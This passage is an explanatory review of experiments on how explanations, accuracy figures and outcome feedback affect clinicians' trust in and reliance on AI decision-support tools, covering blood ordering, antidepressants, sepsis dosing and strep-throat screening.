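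The researchers also found that clinicians often cited scientific literature when they checked one another's suggestions. Yang, Hao and colleagues therefore designed a tool that places published evidence beside the AI's suggestion (*Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, 2023). It uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to find and summarise relevant studies. The display also lists the patient's details, medical history and laboratory results, so a doctor can compare the patient with the people in a study. Yang said in Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023) that the group made prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care.

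The doctors originally wanted to know whether the tool had been through a trial, but the studies it displays are about the treatment, which may work well even if the AI often recommends it to the wrong patients. Yang argues that such evidence can still help a doctor judge whether the AI is right in a specific case. That is plausible when the patients in the study resemble the doctor's patient.

To make that comparison, the doctor needs more than a trial's main result. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), a forerunner of Yang's tool, discusses PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome), a standard framework for clinical questions. If a trial summary leaves out the comparison, the doctor cannot calculate ΔP from it, even though the full article contains the figure.

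Which studies the tool retrieves also matters a lot. Suppose researchers have run 40 trials of a useless drug. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one will show a benefit by chance. A tool that searches only for studies supporting the AI's suggestion could display that one trial and summarize it accurately. Such a tool can find support for bad advice as well as good, so doctors learn little from the support. To reject wrong recommendations, they also need to see the evidence against them.

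The accounts of how clinicians responded to the tool come from interviews, which can show what doctors want from it. The title of the Newswise article refers to an increase in trust, but an increase would not show that the evidence had calibrated that trust. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* has the stricter aim of convincing clinicians to accept the AI's correct suggestions and reject its errors. Testing this would require clinicians to decide on cases where some of the suggestions were wrong.

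### Later systems

Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *CellAwareGNN* builds on TxGNN by adding single-cell data, and *DBR-X* (Gonzalez Cavazos, 2025) pairs a module that predicts drug-disease links with one that identifies paths. *molIEreVIS* (2026), a design study, comes closer to a combined explanation because it helps experts examine several kinds of evidence behind a drug-repurposing prediction.

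Doctors can also use language-model tools, such as OpenEvidence, that answer clinical questions with references. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* recommends tools that cite sources, but it tells physicians to check those sources because language models can invent information. A real reference may also fail to support the sentence beside it, and a doctor can find this out only by opening the article.

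Doctors may not notice such errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

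### A display with a pathway and a trial

A display for drug A could combine the two designs and correct some of their weaknesses. In this invented example, the pathway includes the missing verbs and the type of evidence for each step, and the trial summary includes a comparison group.

| Part of the display | Content | What a doctor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Prescribe drug A for seven days. | Whether the patient can safely take it |
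| Pathway, step 1 | Drug A blocks an enzyme that builds bacterial cell walls, and the bacteria burst. Evidence: laboratory experiments. | Whether the experiments used the bacteria that infect sinuses, and a dose that patients can tolerate |
| Pathway, step 2 | With fewer bacteria, the swelling goes down and the sinuses drain. Evidence: inference from how the disease works. | Whether anyone has measured this in patients |
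| Trial population | 200 adults with symptoms for at least ten days and a laboratory test showing bacterial infection | Whether this patient would have qualified |
| Trial result | 80 of 100 patients recovered within two weeks on drug A, and 60 of 100 on placebo. | Whether other trials found the same, and whether the outcome matters to this patient |

The patient has had symptoms for eleven days, but suppose nobody has tested her for bacteria. She might not have qualified for the trial. The trial's summary alone does not show how much this matters, but the pathway does, because drug A has no bacteria to kill if her infection is viral.

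The doctor can then adjust the trial's result. ΔP was 0.20 among patients with bacterial infections, and the pathway implies that it should be about zero among patients with viral ones. If the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that this infection is bacterial, the expected benefit is:

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.10

Drug A would then add about 10 recoveries per 100 patients like her, half as many as in the trial. The doctor might test for bacteria before prescribing it. But the estimate that drug A adds no recoveries in viral infections comes from the pathway alone, and would be wrong if the drug also reduced swelling directly or had an undiscovered harmful effect.

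## Blood orders before surgery: adding clinical reasons to a recommendation

Doctors need time to check a pathway and a trial, as in the display for drug A. A simpler display would add a few sentences of clinical explanation to the AI's output. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood before operations. The clinicians moved further towards the AI's advice when it included an explanation, but the experiment does not show whether they were right to do so.

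### The decision and the three displays

Before an operation, a doctor asks the blood bank to set aside units, or bags, of red blood cells. Ordering too few may leave a bleeding patient waiting for blood, while ordering too many keeps blood from other patients who need it. Many hospitals use a fixed schedule that sets the same number of units for everyone who has a given operation.

Park, Ock and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, held group discussions with 14 staff at a large hospital in Seoul about an AI system for chest surgery. The system recommends how many units of blood to order for each patient, based on the planned procedure, laboratory results and other patient details. One participant described routinely ordering three units that patients often did not need. A blood bank worker said excessive orders make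 the stock look plentiful but leave little usable blood for an emergency.

In Hur and colleagues' experiment, clinicians made a decision before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. One display gave only the AI's result, another added a SHAP chart, and a third added both the chart and a written clinical interpretation. Each display came with six patient vignettes, and the researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour one of them.

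### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains that the method runs the model with different sets of inputs and averages each input's contribution.

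Suppose a model uses a patient's low haemoglobin (the protein in red cells that carries oxygen) and her planned operation, the removal of a whole lung, to predict how many units of blood she will need.

| Inputs available to the model | Predicted need |
|---|---|
| Neither (average patient) | 1.0 units |
| Low haemoglobin only | 1.6 units |
| Removal of a lung only | 2.0 units |
| Both | 3.0 units |

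The contribution of haemoglobin depends on when it enters the calculation. It adds 0.6 units if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes after the operation. SHAP averages the two:

SHAP value of haemoglobin = ½ × (1.6 − 1.0) + ½ × (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.8

SHAP value of the operation = ½ × (2.0 − 1.0) + ½ × (3.0 − 1.6) = 1.2

The values always add up to the prediction, here 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 units. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders, so the software uses shortcuts or estimates.

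A surgeon can't conclude from this that treating the patient's anaemia would save 0.8 units, because the value only describes how the model uses haemoglobin. If surgeons in the training records had transfused patients out of habit after lung removals, the operation would receive a large SHAP value even when patients didn't need the blood. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* similarly warns that its own SHAP rankings are specific to the model and don't prove a biological order of importance.

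Doctors may also need help to read the chart. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff generally liked SHAP charts, but one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and some wanted to see the normal range for each measurement. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

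### Restating the inputs or explaining the need

A written interpretation could put the chart into words or explain why the patient may need blood. These invented texts show the difference.

| Type of text | Content |
|---|---|
| Restated inputs | The recommendation of three units is high because the patient has low haemoglobin and is having a lung removed. |
| Causal chain | Removing the lung means cutting large blood vessels, so the patient may bleed heavily. She has little haemoglobin to begin with, so even a moderate loss could leave her blood unable to carry enough oxygen. Transfused red cells would restore that capacity. |

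The first text saves the surgeon from reading the chart but adds no reason to believe the recommendation. The second gives the surgeon something to check against the patient. One of Park and colleagues' participants reasoned this way. The participant said that earlier abdominal surgery affects how tissues stick together and so probably increases the need for blood, and wondered how far the algorithm took this into account.

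The "clinical interpretation" seems closer to the first type, given its name and the chart of inputs it accompanied, but the term could cover either. Hur and colleagues did not compare the two types, so we can't attribute their results to a causal chain. They also did not test the text without the chart.

Presenting the reasons as text may matter as much as their medical content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method of feature attribution among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version of the simpler method did better than the SHAP chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text.

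None of Hur and colleagues' three displays was designed to show a success rate. For a blood order, the success rate could be the share of similar patients for whom the recommended number of units was enough. Suppose three units would have been enough for 95 of 100 such patients, and two units for 93. The third unit would then help about 2 patients in 100. The hospital could work out both figures from the same records, because a patient who used one unit would have been covered by either order. This is easier than with drug A, where nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. The figures would still mislead if surgeons transfuse more just because more blood is available.

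### Acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability

All four measures rose when the chart was added, and rose again with the written interpretation. The overall averages for the first three measures below are calculated from subgroup averages.

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (maximum 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
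| Satisfaction with the explanation (maximum 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

For a clinician who first chose two units and then saw a recommendation of four, these weights of advice correspond to final orders of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 units. The chart and the text thus had similar effects on the order. The chart had the larger effect on satisfaction, but the result-only display's low score is unsurprising because it contained no explanation.

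The extra text did not make the system seem more complicated to clinicians. On a five-point scale, their agreement that it was unnecessarily complex stayed just under 2 with all three displays. Their agreement that they felt very confident using it rose from 2.75 to 3.30 with the chart and to 3.49 with the text.

The pattern varied with seniority. The reported averages imply that the sample included 11 faculty members, 9 fellows (doctors in specialist training) and 43 residents (doctors at an earlier stage of training). Each cell below gives the three displays' averages in the same order as before.

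| Group | Weight of advice | Trust | Satisfaction | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34, 0.57, 0.73 | 24.6, 28.7, 30.5 | 15.9, 28.6, 31.5 | 60.7, 78.4, 78.9 |
| Fellows | 0.61, 0.75, 0.77 | 27.3, 29.7, 31.3 | 18.6, 26.9, 33.7 | 67.2, 76.4, 76.4 |
| Residents | 0.51, 0.59, 0.73 | 25.7, 28.8, 31.0 | 19.3, 26.6, 31.6 | 58.8, 64.4, 70.4 |

Faculty gave the bare result the least weight, but with the full display they gave the advice as much weight as residents did. Most of the faculty's increase came with the chart, while most of the residents' came with the text. Senior doctors may need less help understanding what a list of inputs means for a patient, though 11 people are too few to show this. The differences in weight of advice among the fellows could be due to chance (p = 0.135), which is unsurprising because there were only nine fellows and they already gave the bare result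 considerable weight.

Among the 20 or so clinicians from surgical departments, trust rose without a clear rise in reliance. Their trust went from 25.1 to 30.9 and their satisfaction from 18.0 to 31.0, but their weight of advice, the measure of reliance, went only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). In emergency departments, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. Surgical staff may have had firmer views about how much blood an operation requires. A hospital that surveyed only their trust would have overestimated how much the explanations changed their orders.

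### Acceptance is not appropriate reliance

Hur and colleagues varied the explanation and measured how far clinicians accepted the advice. They did not compare responses to right and wrong advice or report whether the final orders were more accurate, so the experiment supports a claim about acceptance but not about appropriate reliance. Suppose the clinician who moved from two units towards four was treating a patient who needed only two. Adding the written interpretation to the chart would have made the order worse, from 3.2 units to 3.5, but the weight of advice would be the same as if the patient had needed four.

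Researchers could include wrong advice in such an experiment fairly easily. Park and colleagues' participants pointed out that the algorithm does not account for earlier allergic reactions to transfusions or a need for rare blood. Researchers could write vignettes in which one of these facts makes the recommendation unsuitable, and test whether a causal chain helps clinicians notice. Clinicians may not fully understand the system, since many participants in the Seoul discussions still called it a "black box" and understood it only partly, even with its explanation functions.

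### Antidepressants with right and wrong recommendations

An earlier experiment did include wrong advice, along with reasons and probabilities. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with a simulated AI's recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

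The recommendations came with either no explanation, a placebo explanation, four features of the patient's history, or prescribing rules written by two experts. The placebo explanation was only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes. One rule was to favour a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Such a rule is a very short causal chain because it connects a property of the drug to the patient's problem.

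Every recommendation also showed the predicted probability that the patient would continue the drug for at least three months. This resembles a success rate, but it is a prediction for one patient rather than a count of past cases, and it concerns continued use rather than recovery. The display with prescribing rules was therefore fairly close to a combined explanation. Clinicians could also make some comparisons, because they saw the probabilities for four other drugs. But the top recommendation's probability was always between 0.70 and 0.80, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so clinicians could not use it to detect errors.

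Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice it was 0.356, although the simulated AI alone would have scored 0.667.

| Explanation | Score after right advice | Score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice made clinicians' choices worse, but right advice did not reliably improve them. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of features, the only type of explanation with which the score was statistically reliably below the unaided score. The experiment does not show that clinical reasons protect against wrong advice. Clinicians given wrong advice scored higher with prescribing rules than with a list of features, but scores did not differ reliably between the types of explanation.

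The type of explanation also made no measurable difference to how helpful clinicians rated the recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that such ratings cannot predict whether a decision-support tool will succeed. Experience with machine learning seemed to matter more to whether clinicians followed the advice. Those who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar.

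### Doses for intensive-care patients

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied a decision with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw the patient's data either alone or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses and an explanation.

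The AI's doses changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors who saw only the AI's dose prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who had no advice for the same patient. With the explanation added, the average difference was 85. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

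The content of the explanation may account for this. The AI Clinician was trained on hospital records by reinforcement learning. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses to everyone in a group. The explanation listed the five features in which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor might learn that a patient's heart rate was typical of the group, but this is not a reason for giving more fluid. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Even the display of other doctors' doses gave no success rate, because it did not show how their patients had fared.

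After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. When asked what evidence would matter to their use of such a system, they rated randomised trials above observational studies (3.33 versus 3.01). Later research confirmed that their doses would be hard to score. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians with the same information about a patient prescribed widely different amounts before seeing any advice.

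### Screening prescriptions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied whether explanations help people adjust their trust to the quality of the advice. In their study, 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems worked with a mock-up that recommended accepting or rejecting a prescription, and rated their own trust. YangLu, in *Clinical decision support*, says the study compared five conditions, each with right and wrong recommendations. Four conditions each had one type of explanation (feature-based, example-based, counterfactual or global), and the fifth had none.

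*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* reports that practitioners found two of the four types of explanation easier to understand, but that explanations in general could lead to over-reliance. None of the four types was a causal chain or was meant to give a success rate. In interviews reported in *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024), practitioners asked for facts about the tool, such as what data it had learned from and how recent the model was. They also wanted guidance on interpreting the explanations, and worried that the tool would add to their work.

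### Why the results differ

Hur and colleagues' result looks much more favourable to explanations than the others, partly because any movement towards the advice increased their score. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, scores rose only when a clinician chose a better drug. An explanation that made right and wrong advice equally persuasive could therefore raise scores in Hur's experiment but not in Jacobs's.

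Explanations did not always increase acceptance. Nagendran and colleagues also measured movement towards the advice and found that a list of features had no extra effect, whereas a SHAP chart affected blood orders. Even without an explanation, the intensive care doctors may have been as willing to follow the AI's doses as they would ever be. Or the features may have been less convincing, because being typical of a group does not justify a dose as obviously as low haemoglobin justifies having blood ready. A systematic review summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* supports the second possibility. It found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, but can have no effect or reduce trust when they are confusing or poorly suited to the task.

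The form of the decision may also matter. A clinician who has chosen two units and sees a recommendation of four can compromise on three, but a clinician choosing between two antidepressants has no middle option. In the blood-ordering experiment, clinicians also gave a first answer and then had an explicit chance to revise it. They saw all three displays, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected the fullest one to do best. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians gave one answer per scenario and read that each recommendation came from a different model, so they had no way to learn how far to trust the AI.

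These differences also affect how much we can learn from a questionnaire. Hur and colleagues found that trust, satisfaction and usability were correlated with acceptance, whereas in intensive care the rated usefulness of explanations was unrelated to the doses. Part of the first correlation could come from the displays, because the fuller ones raised both the ratings and the acceptance. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a clinician who likes a particular explanation will rely on it more, and it is even weaker evidence that the clinician will rely on it in the right cases.

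## Telehealth screening for strep throat: accuracy figures beside explanations

In the blood-ordering experiment, clinicians' trust and reliance both rose as the display explained more. By contrast, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found that clinicians agreed with an AI much more often than with a familiar clinical score. Yet they trusted the AI less than the score with two of its three displays, including one that showed how accurate the AI was.

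### A clinical score and three AI displays

Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics to relieve symptoms, prevent complications and stop it from spreading. Antibiotics don't help against a viral sore throat. A swab can tell the two apart, but clinicians who see a patient by video usually have no test result. From signs and symptoms alone, physicians identify strep correctly only slightly more than half the time.

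Gomez and colleagues analysed responses from 121 American clinicians who practised telehealth: 48 physicians, 13 nurse practitioners and 60 physician assistants. Each clinician judged eight patients from a short description and a photograph of the throat. For each patient, the clinician predicted whether the patient had strep, then chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a strep test.

For the first four patients, clinicians saw the Modified Centor score, a standard checklist that combines the patient's age with four signs (fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and no cough) to give a likelihood of strep. For the other four, they saw a mock-up of an AI that labelled each patient positive or negative. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three versions of the AI.

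| Version | What it showed beside the verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance figures | The AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, next to those of the rapid strep test |
| Feature contributions | A bar chart of how far redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue counted for or against strep |
| Similar examples | Two past cases that looked like the patient's and had the same verdict, and two with the opposite verdict |

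Sensitivity is the share of patients with strep who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. The positive and negative predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results, respectively, that are correct.

### More correct answers, lower trust

| | Clinical score | AI with performance figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar examples |
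|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases correctly ruled out | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (maximum 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Rated understanding (maximum 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

The AI's verdict was right for every patient, so a clinician's rate of agreement with it was also their accuracy. Clinicians under-relied on it, rejecting nearly four in ten of its positive verdicts.

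The large gain over the clinical score is partly due to the study's design. The score displayed only a likelihood of strep, 11–17% for patients who had it and 5–10% for those who didn't, and the researchers counted the higher range as advice to answer "positive". A clinician who read 17% as meaning strep was unlikely would have answered "negative" and been marked wrong. The clinicians also judged different patients with the score than with the AI, and always used the score first.

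Every group saw supporting information with the AI's verdict, so the experiment can compare the three types of information but can't show that explanations improved accuracy. Clinicians agreed with the AI more when shown similar examples than when shown feature contributions, mainly because they ruled out strep in more of the patients who didn't have it. Agreement among clinicians shown performance figures fell between the two and did not differ reliably from agreement among those shown examples.

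The trust ratings should be read with the same caution. After allowing for differences between participants, Gomez and colleagues estimate that trust was 0.41 points lower with performance figures than with the clinical score, and 0.24 points lower with feature contributions. The difference between similar examples and the clinical score could be due to chance. Clinicians may have trusted the score more because they already knew it and professional bodies such as the American College of Physicians endorse it. Trust did not differ reliably among the three AI versions (p = 0.59), so the accuracy figures may not have lowered trust in the AI. Clinicians might have trusted an AI recommendation shown alone even less.

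Clinicians who saw performance figures or feature contributions also sent more patients without strep for a test than they did with the score. Gomez and colleagues interpret this as a further sign of distrust, but it could equally be a sensible way to use an unfamiliar tool. A clinician can accept the AI's prediction as the best guess and still want a test in case it is wrong. The AI made no mistakes in this experiment, so the extra tests could only add cost and make telehealth less convenient.

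Other research also finds that trust ratings predict reliance poorly. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Their rated trust correlated with their agreement with the AI at 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

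### What the performance figures leave out

The performance figures describe the AI as a diagnostic test and give no success rate for antibiotics.

Even as a guide to diagnosis, they take some care to use, because predictive values depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have strep, it detects 90 cases and raises 180 false alarms. If 500 have strep, it detects 450 and raises 100 false alarms:

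positive predictive value when 10% have strep = 90 / (90 + 180) = 33%

positive predictive value when 50% have strep = 450 / (450 + 100) = 82%

Half of the patients in the experiment had strep, but the clinical score put each patient's likelihood of strep at 17% or less. A clinician who applied the 82% figure to a group in which only 10% have strep would trust positive predictions far too much.

To decide on treatment, the clinician also needs to know what antibiotics achieve. Suppose that 90 of 100 strep patients recover within a week with antibiotics and 75 of 100 without them, a difference in rates (ΔP) of 0.15, and that antibiotics make no difference to anyone else. The expected benefit for a patient with a positive verdict is then the predictive value multiplied by ΔP:

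when 10% have strep: 0.33 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05

when 50% have strep: 0.82 × 0.15 ≈ 0.12

The same AI and the same drug would produce about 5 extra recoveries per 100 treated patients in one group and 12 in the other. This estimate leaves out complications and transmission, which are also reasons to treat. A more accurate AI would raise the predictive value but not the antibiotic's effectiveness. Gomez and colleagues' display gave clinicians part of the information needed to calculate the predictive value and none about how well the antibiotic works.

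### Learning from outcomes

People can also judge a system by seeing how its predictions turn out. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared this kind of experience with explanations of the model. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 crowdworkers and then with 711 from another platform. Participants read information about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including each person's ratings of the other, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimate.

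Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a SHAP chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, and some saw a LIME chart of the inputs that mattered for the specific couple. Half of each group also learned, after each final estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues' main measure is the weight of advice, which measures reliance, although they call it "behavioral trust". Outcome feedback raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, but only one of these four effects was statistically reliable, and it depended on the rule for excluding cases in which the first estimate was already close to the AI's. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the evidence that feedback has some effect is stronger than the evidence that it has a larger effect than the charts.

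Greater reliance brought only a small gain in accuracy. Participants who saw neither feedback nor a chart reduced their average error by 14.6% after receiving the AI's predictions. With feedback alone the reduction was 18.5%, and with feedback and the SHAP chart it was 22.1%. Feedback reliably added to the improvement in the first experiment but not the second, and the charts had no reliable effect on accuracy in either. Feedback and charts did not measurably strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

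Feedback generally increased reliance from one couple to the next. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants gave the AI's next prediction less weight when they had followed the AI and ended up further from the truth. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants on average, this reaction tended to reduce their accuracy.

Users can't reliably judge an AI's accuracy from a few outcomes. If an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer of ten cases right, and an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Two users of the same AI could easily reach opposite conclusions about it. A stated accuracy figure from a large test avoids this problem, though people may respond less strongly to a number than to their own experience.

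Outcome feedback is also less informative about treatments, because a patient's recovery, unlike a second date, doesn't settle whether the advice was right.

### Case confidence shown as a frequency

Neither an accuracy figure nor a record of past outcomes identifies which of the AI's predictions to doubt. Case confidence might, if people can make sense of it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether frequencies are easier to use than percentages. They asked 50 people without medical training to classify photographs of 15 skin lesions as benign or cancerous, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of them. Participants saw one of four displays:

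- no confidence figure
- the model's raw confidence as a percentage
- a calibrated percentage, adjusted to match how often such predictions are correct
- the calibrated figure as a frequency

For a calibrated confidence of 72%, according to the last display, the AI would predict that 72 of 100 similar samples were benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

Participants switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident, but only with the frequency display. With either percentage, the AI's confidence had no measurable effect on switching. The frequency display also seemed to reduce false reassurance. When participants and the AI had made the same mistake, participants' confidence in their answer rose by 13 points on average if they had seen no confidence figure, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency display.

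Yet the frequencies did not protect participants from bad advice. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with the frequency display and in 8 of 18 without any confidence figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A confidence figure for each case can help people reject wrong advice only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In one of its three errors, this AI had a raw confidence of 94% on a lesion that 86% of participants had classified correctly by themselves. Relying more on the AI's confidence would make participants do worse on that lesion.

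The benefit may come from the wider spread of numbers participants saw rather than from the frequency format itself. Calibration means that about 72 of 100 predictions made with 72% confidence are correct, and the message could have simply said that. The display instead squared the confidence (0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52), which gave the 51 cases in the message. Squaring exaggerates the gap between sure and unsure predictions, since confidence levels of 60% and 95% become 36 and 90 in 100. Only about a dozen people saw each display, and those who saw the frequencies did not report understanding the AI's confidence any better.

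A success rate can also be given as a percentage or a frequency, such as "80 of 100 similar patients recovered". Cao and colleagues' result gives some reason to test the frequency format, but their figures were about whether a classification was right, and participants did not choose a treatment.

### Explanations of a good AI and a poor one

In the strep-throat experiment, clinicians saw either performance figures or an explanation, but not both. Two other experiments varied explanation and performance independently but did not show participants an accuracy figure.

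In *AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023), 211 people played a game in which they decided whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms. An AI recommended a choice, and after each decision the game showed whether the participant had chosen well. Every participant played once with an AI that was 96% accurate in testing and once with one that was 60% accurate, so they experienced the difference through feedback. One group saw LIME feature attributions, another saw counterfactual explanations, and a third saw no explanation.

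| Recommendations followed | No explanation | Counterfactual | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 96% accuracy | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| AI with 60% accuracy | 84% | 81% | 75% |

Participants given no explanation followed the poor AI as often as the good one. Those shown feature attributions followed the good AI more and the poor AI less than the other groups did. De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that the attributions made the poor AI's uncertainty visible, so people relied more on their own judgement.

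The paper's abstract nevertheless warns that explanations seem to lead to over-reliance when the system may be unreliable. The questionnaire results fit that warning better than participants' behaviour does, because feature attributions raised one measure of trust in a poor system but reduced how often people followed its advice. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants given attributions rated their trust at 4.98 on average, compared with 4.50 for those given no explanation, and the gain did not measurably depend on which AI they had used. Answers to a single direct question about trust did not reliably differ.

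Following a poor AI less often is not always an improvement. A player who knows nothing about mushrooms will be right 60% of the time by always following an AI with 60% accuracy, but only 40% of the time by always doing the opposite. Players gain from rejecting advice only if they reject the recommendations that are wrong, or if avoiding poison matters enough to justify missing some edible mushrooms. De Brito Duarte and colleagues report how often players followed the advice overall, so their figures do not show whether the attributions helped players identify the AI's errors.

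Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, got the opposite result with a poor system. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating. For three applicants, the rating matched the one the researchers had established with trained judges. For the other three, it was 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% received 20%. Participants had to notice the error from the CVs.

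Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the rating. When the rating was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and a careful reader could have noticed the error. For one applicant, the chart showed his final grade counting strongly against him and his English slightly less strongly, although his CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants did notice that something was wrong, as their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 27 points when it erred and 15 when it was right. But raising an applicant's rating by 27 points would still leave it 13 points below what he deserved. When the algorithm was wrong, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to its ratings than those who did not. The charts made no reliable difference when it was right. They also made participants feel that they understood the algorithm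 better. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to expose the errors. They found the opposite effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Feedback may explain why the two experiments conflict. Mushroom players learned after every choice whether it had been a good one, so they could connect bad outcomes with the attributions they had just seen. People rating job applicants got no feedback, and a plausible-looking chart may have reassured them. The form of the answer could also matter, as it may have with blood orders, because someone who sees a rating of 20% can adjust upwards from it and stop too soon. An experiment could test the role of feedback by varying feedback and explanations separately, with both good and poor advice. Ahn and colleagues varied the two separately and found no interaction, but they used only one AI, which was better than the participants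 on average.

### No direct test of the combination

A literature search found no experiment that gave people AI recommendations and independently varied a causal chain and the success rate of the recommended action. The experiments on lay judges came close to varying both independently, but they involved no AI and gave participants no decision to make. In the experiments on strep throat, speed dating, skin lesions, mushrooms and job applicants, the explanations described the model or past cases, and the figures or feedback showed how good the model's outputs were.

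Results about system accuracy can't substitute for results about treatment success rates, because clinicians should respond to the two figures differently. If a clinician learns that an AI is often wrong about strep, it makes sense to order a test. If she learns that the recommended antibiotic seldom helps patients who do have strep, she needs to consider another treatment, because a more certain diagnosis won't help. A causal explanation might help her choose one, or might make her too reluctant to give up the first. An experiment could distinguish these effects only if it included recommendations for treatments that did not work.

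## Doctors and medical students given explanations for wrong advice

In the strep-throat experiment, the AI was never wrong and did not recommend a treatment. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked medical students to choose drugs with help from an AI that recommended the wrong one in about a quarter of cases. Some students also read an explanation of why the recommended drug should work. The explanations improved these students' final answers when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

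### Fifteen prescriptions

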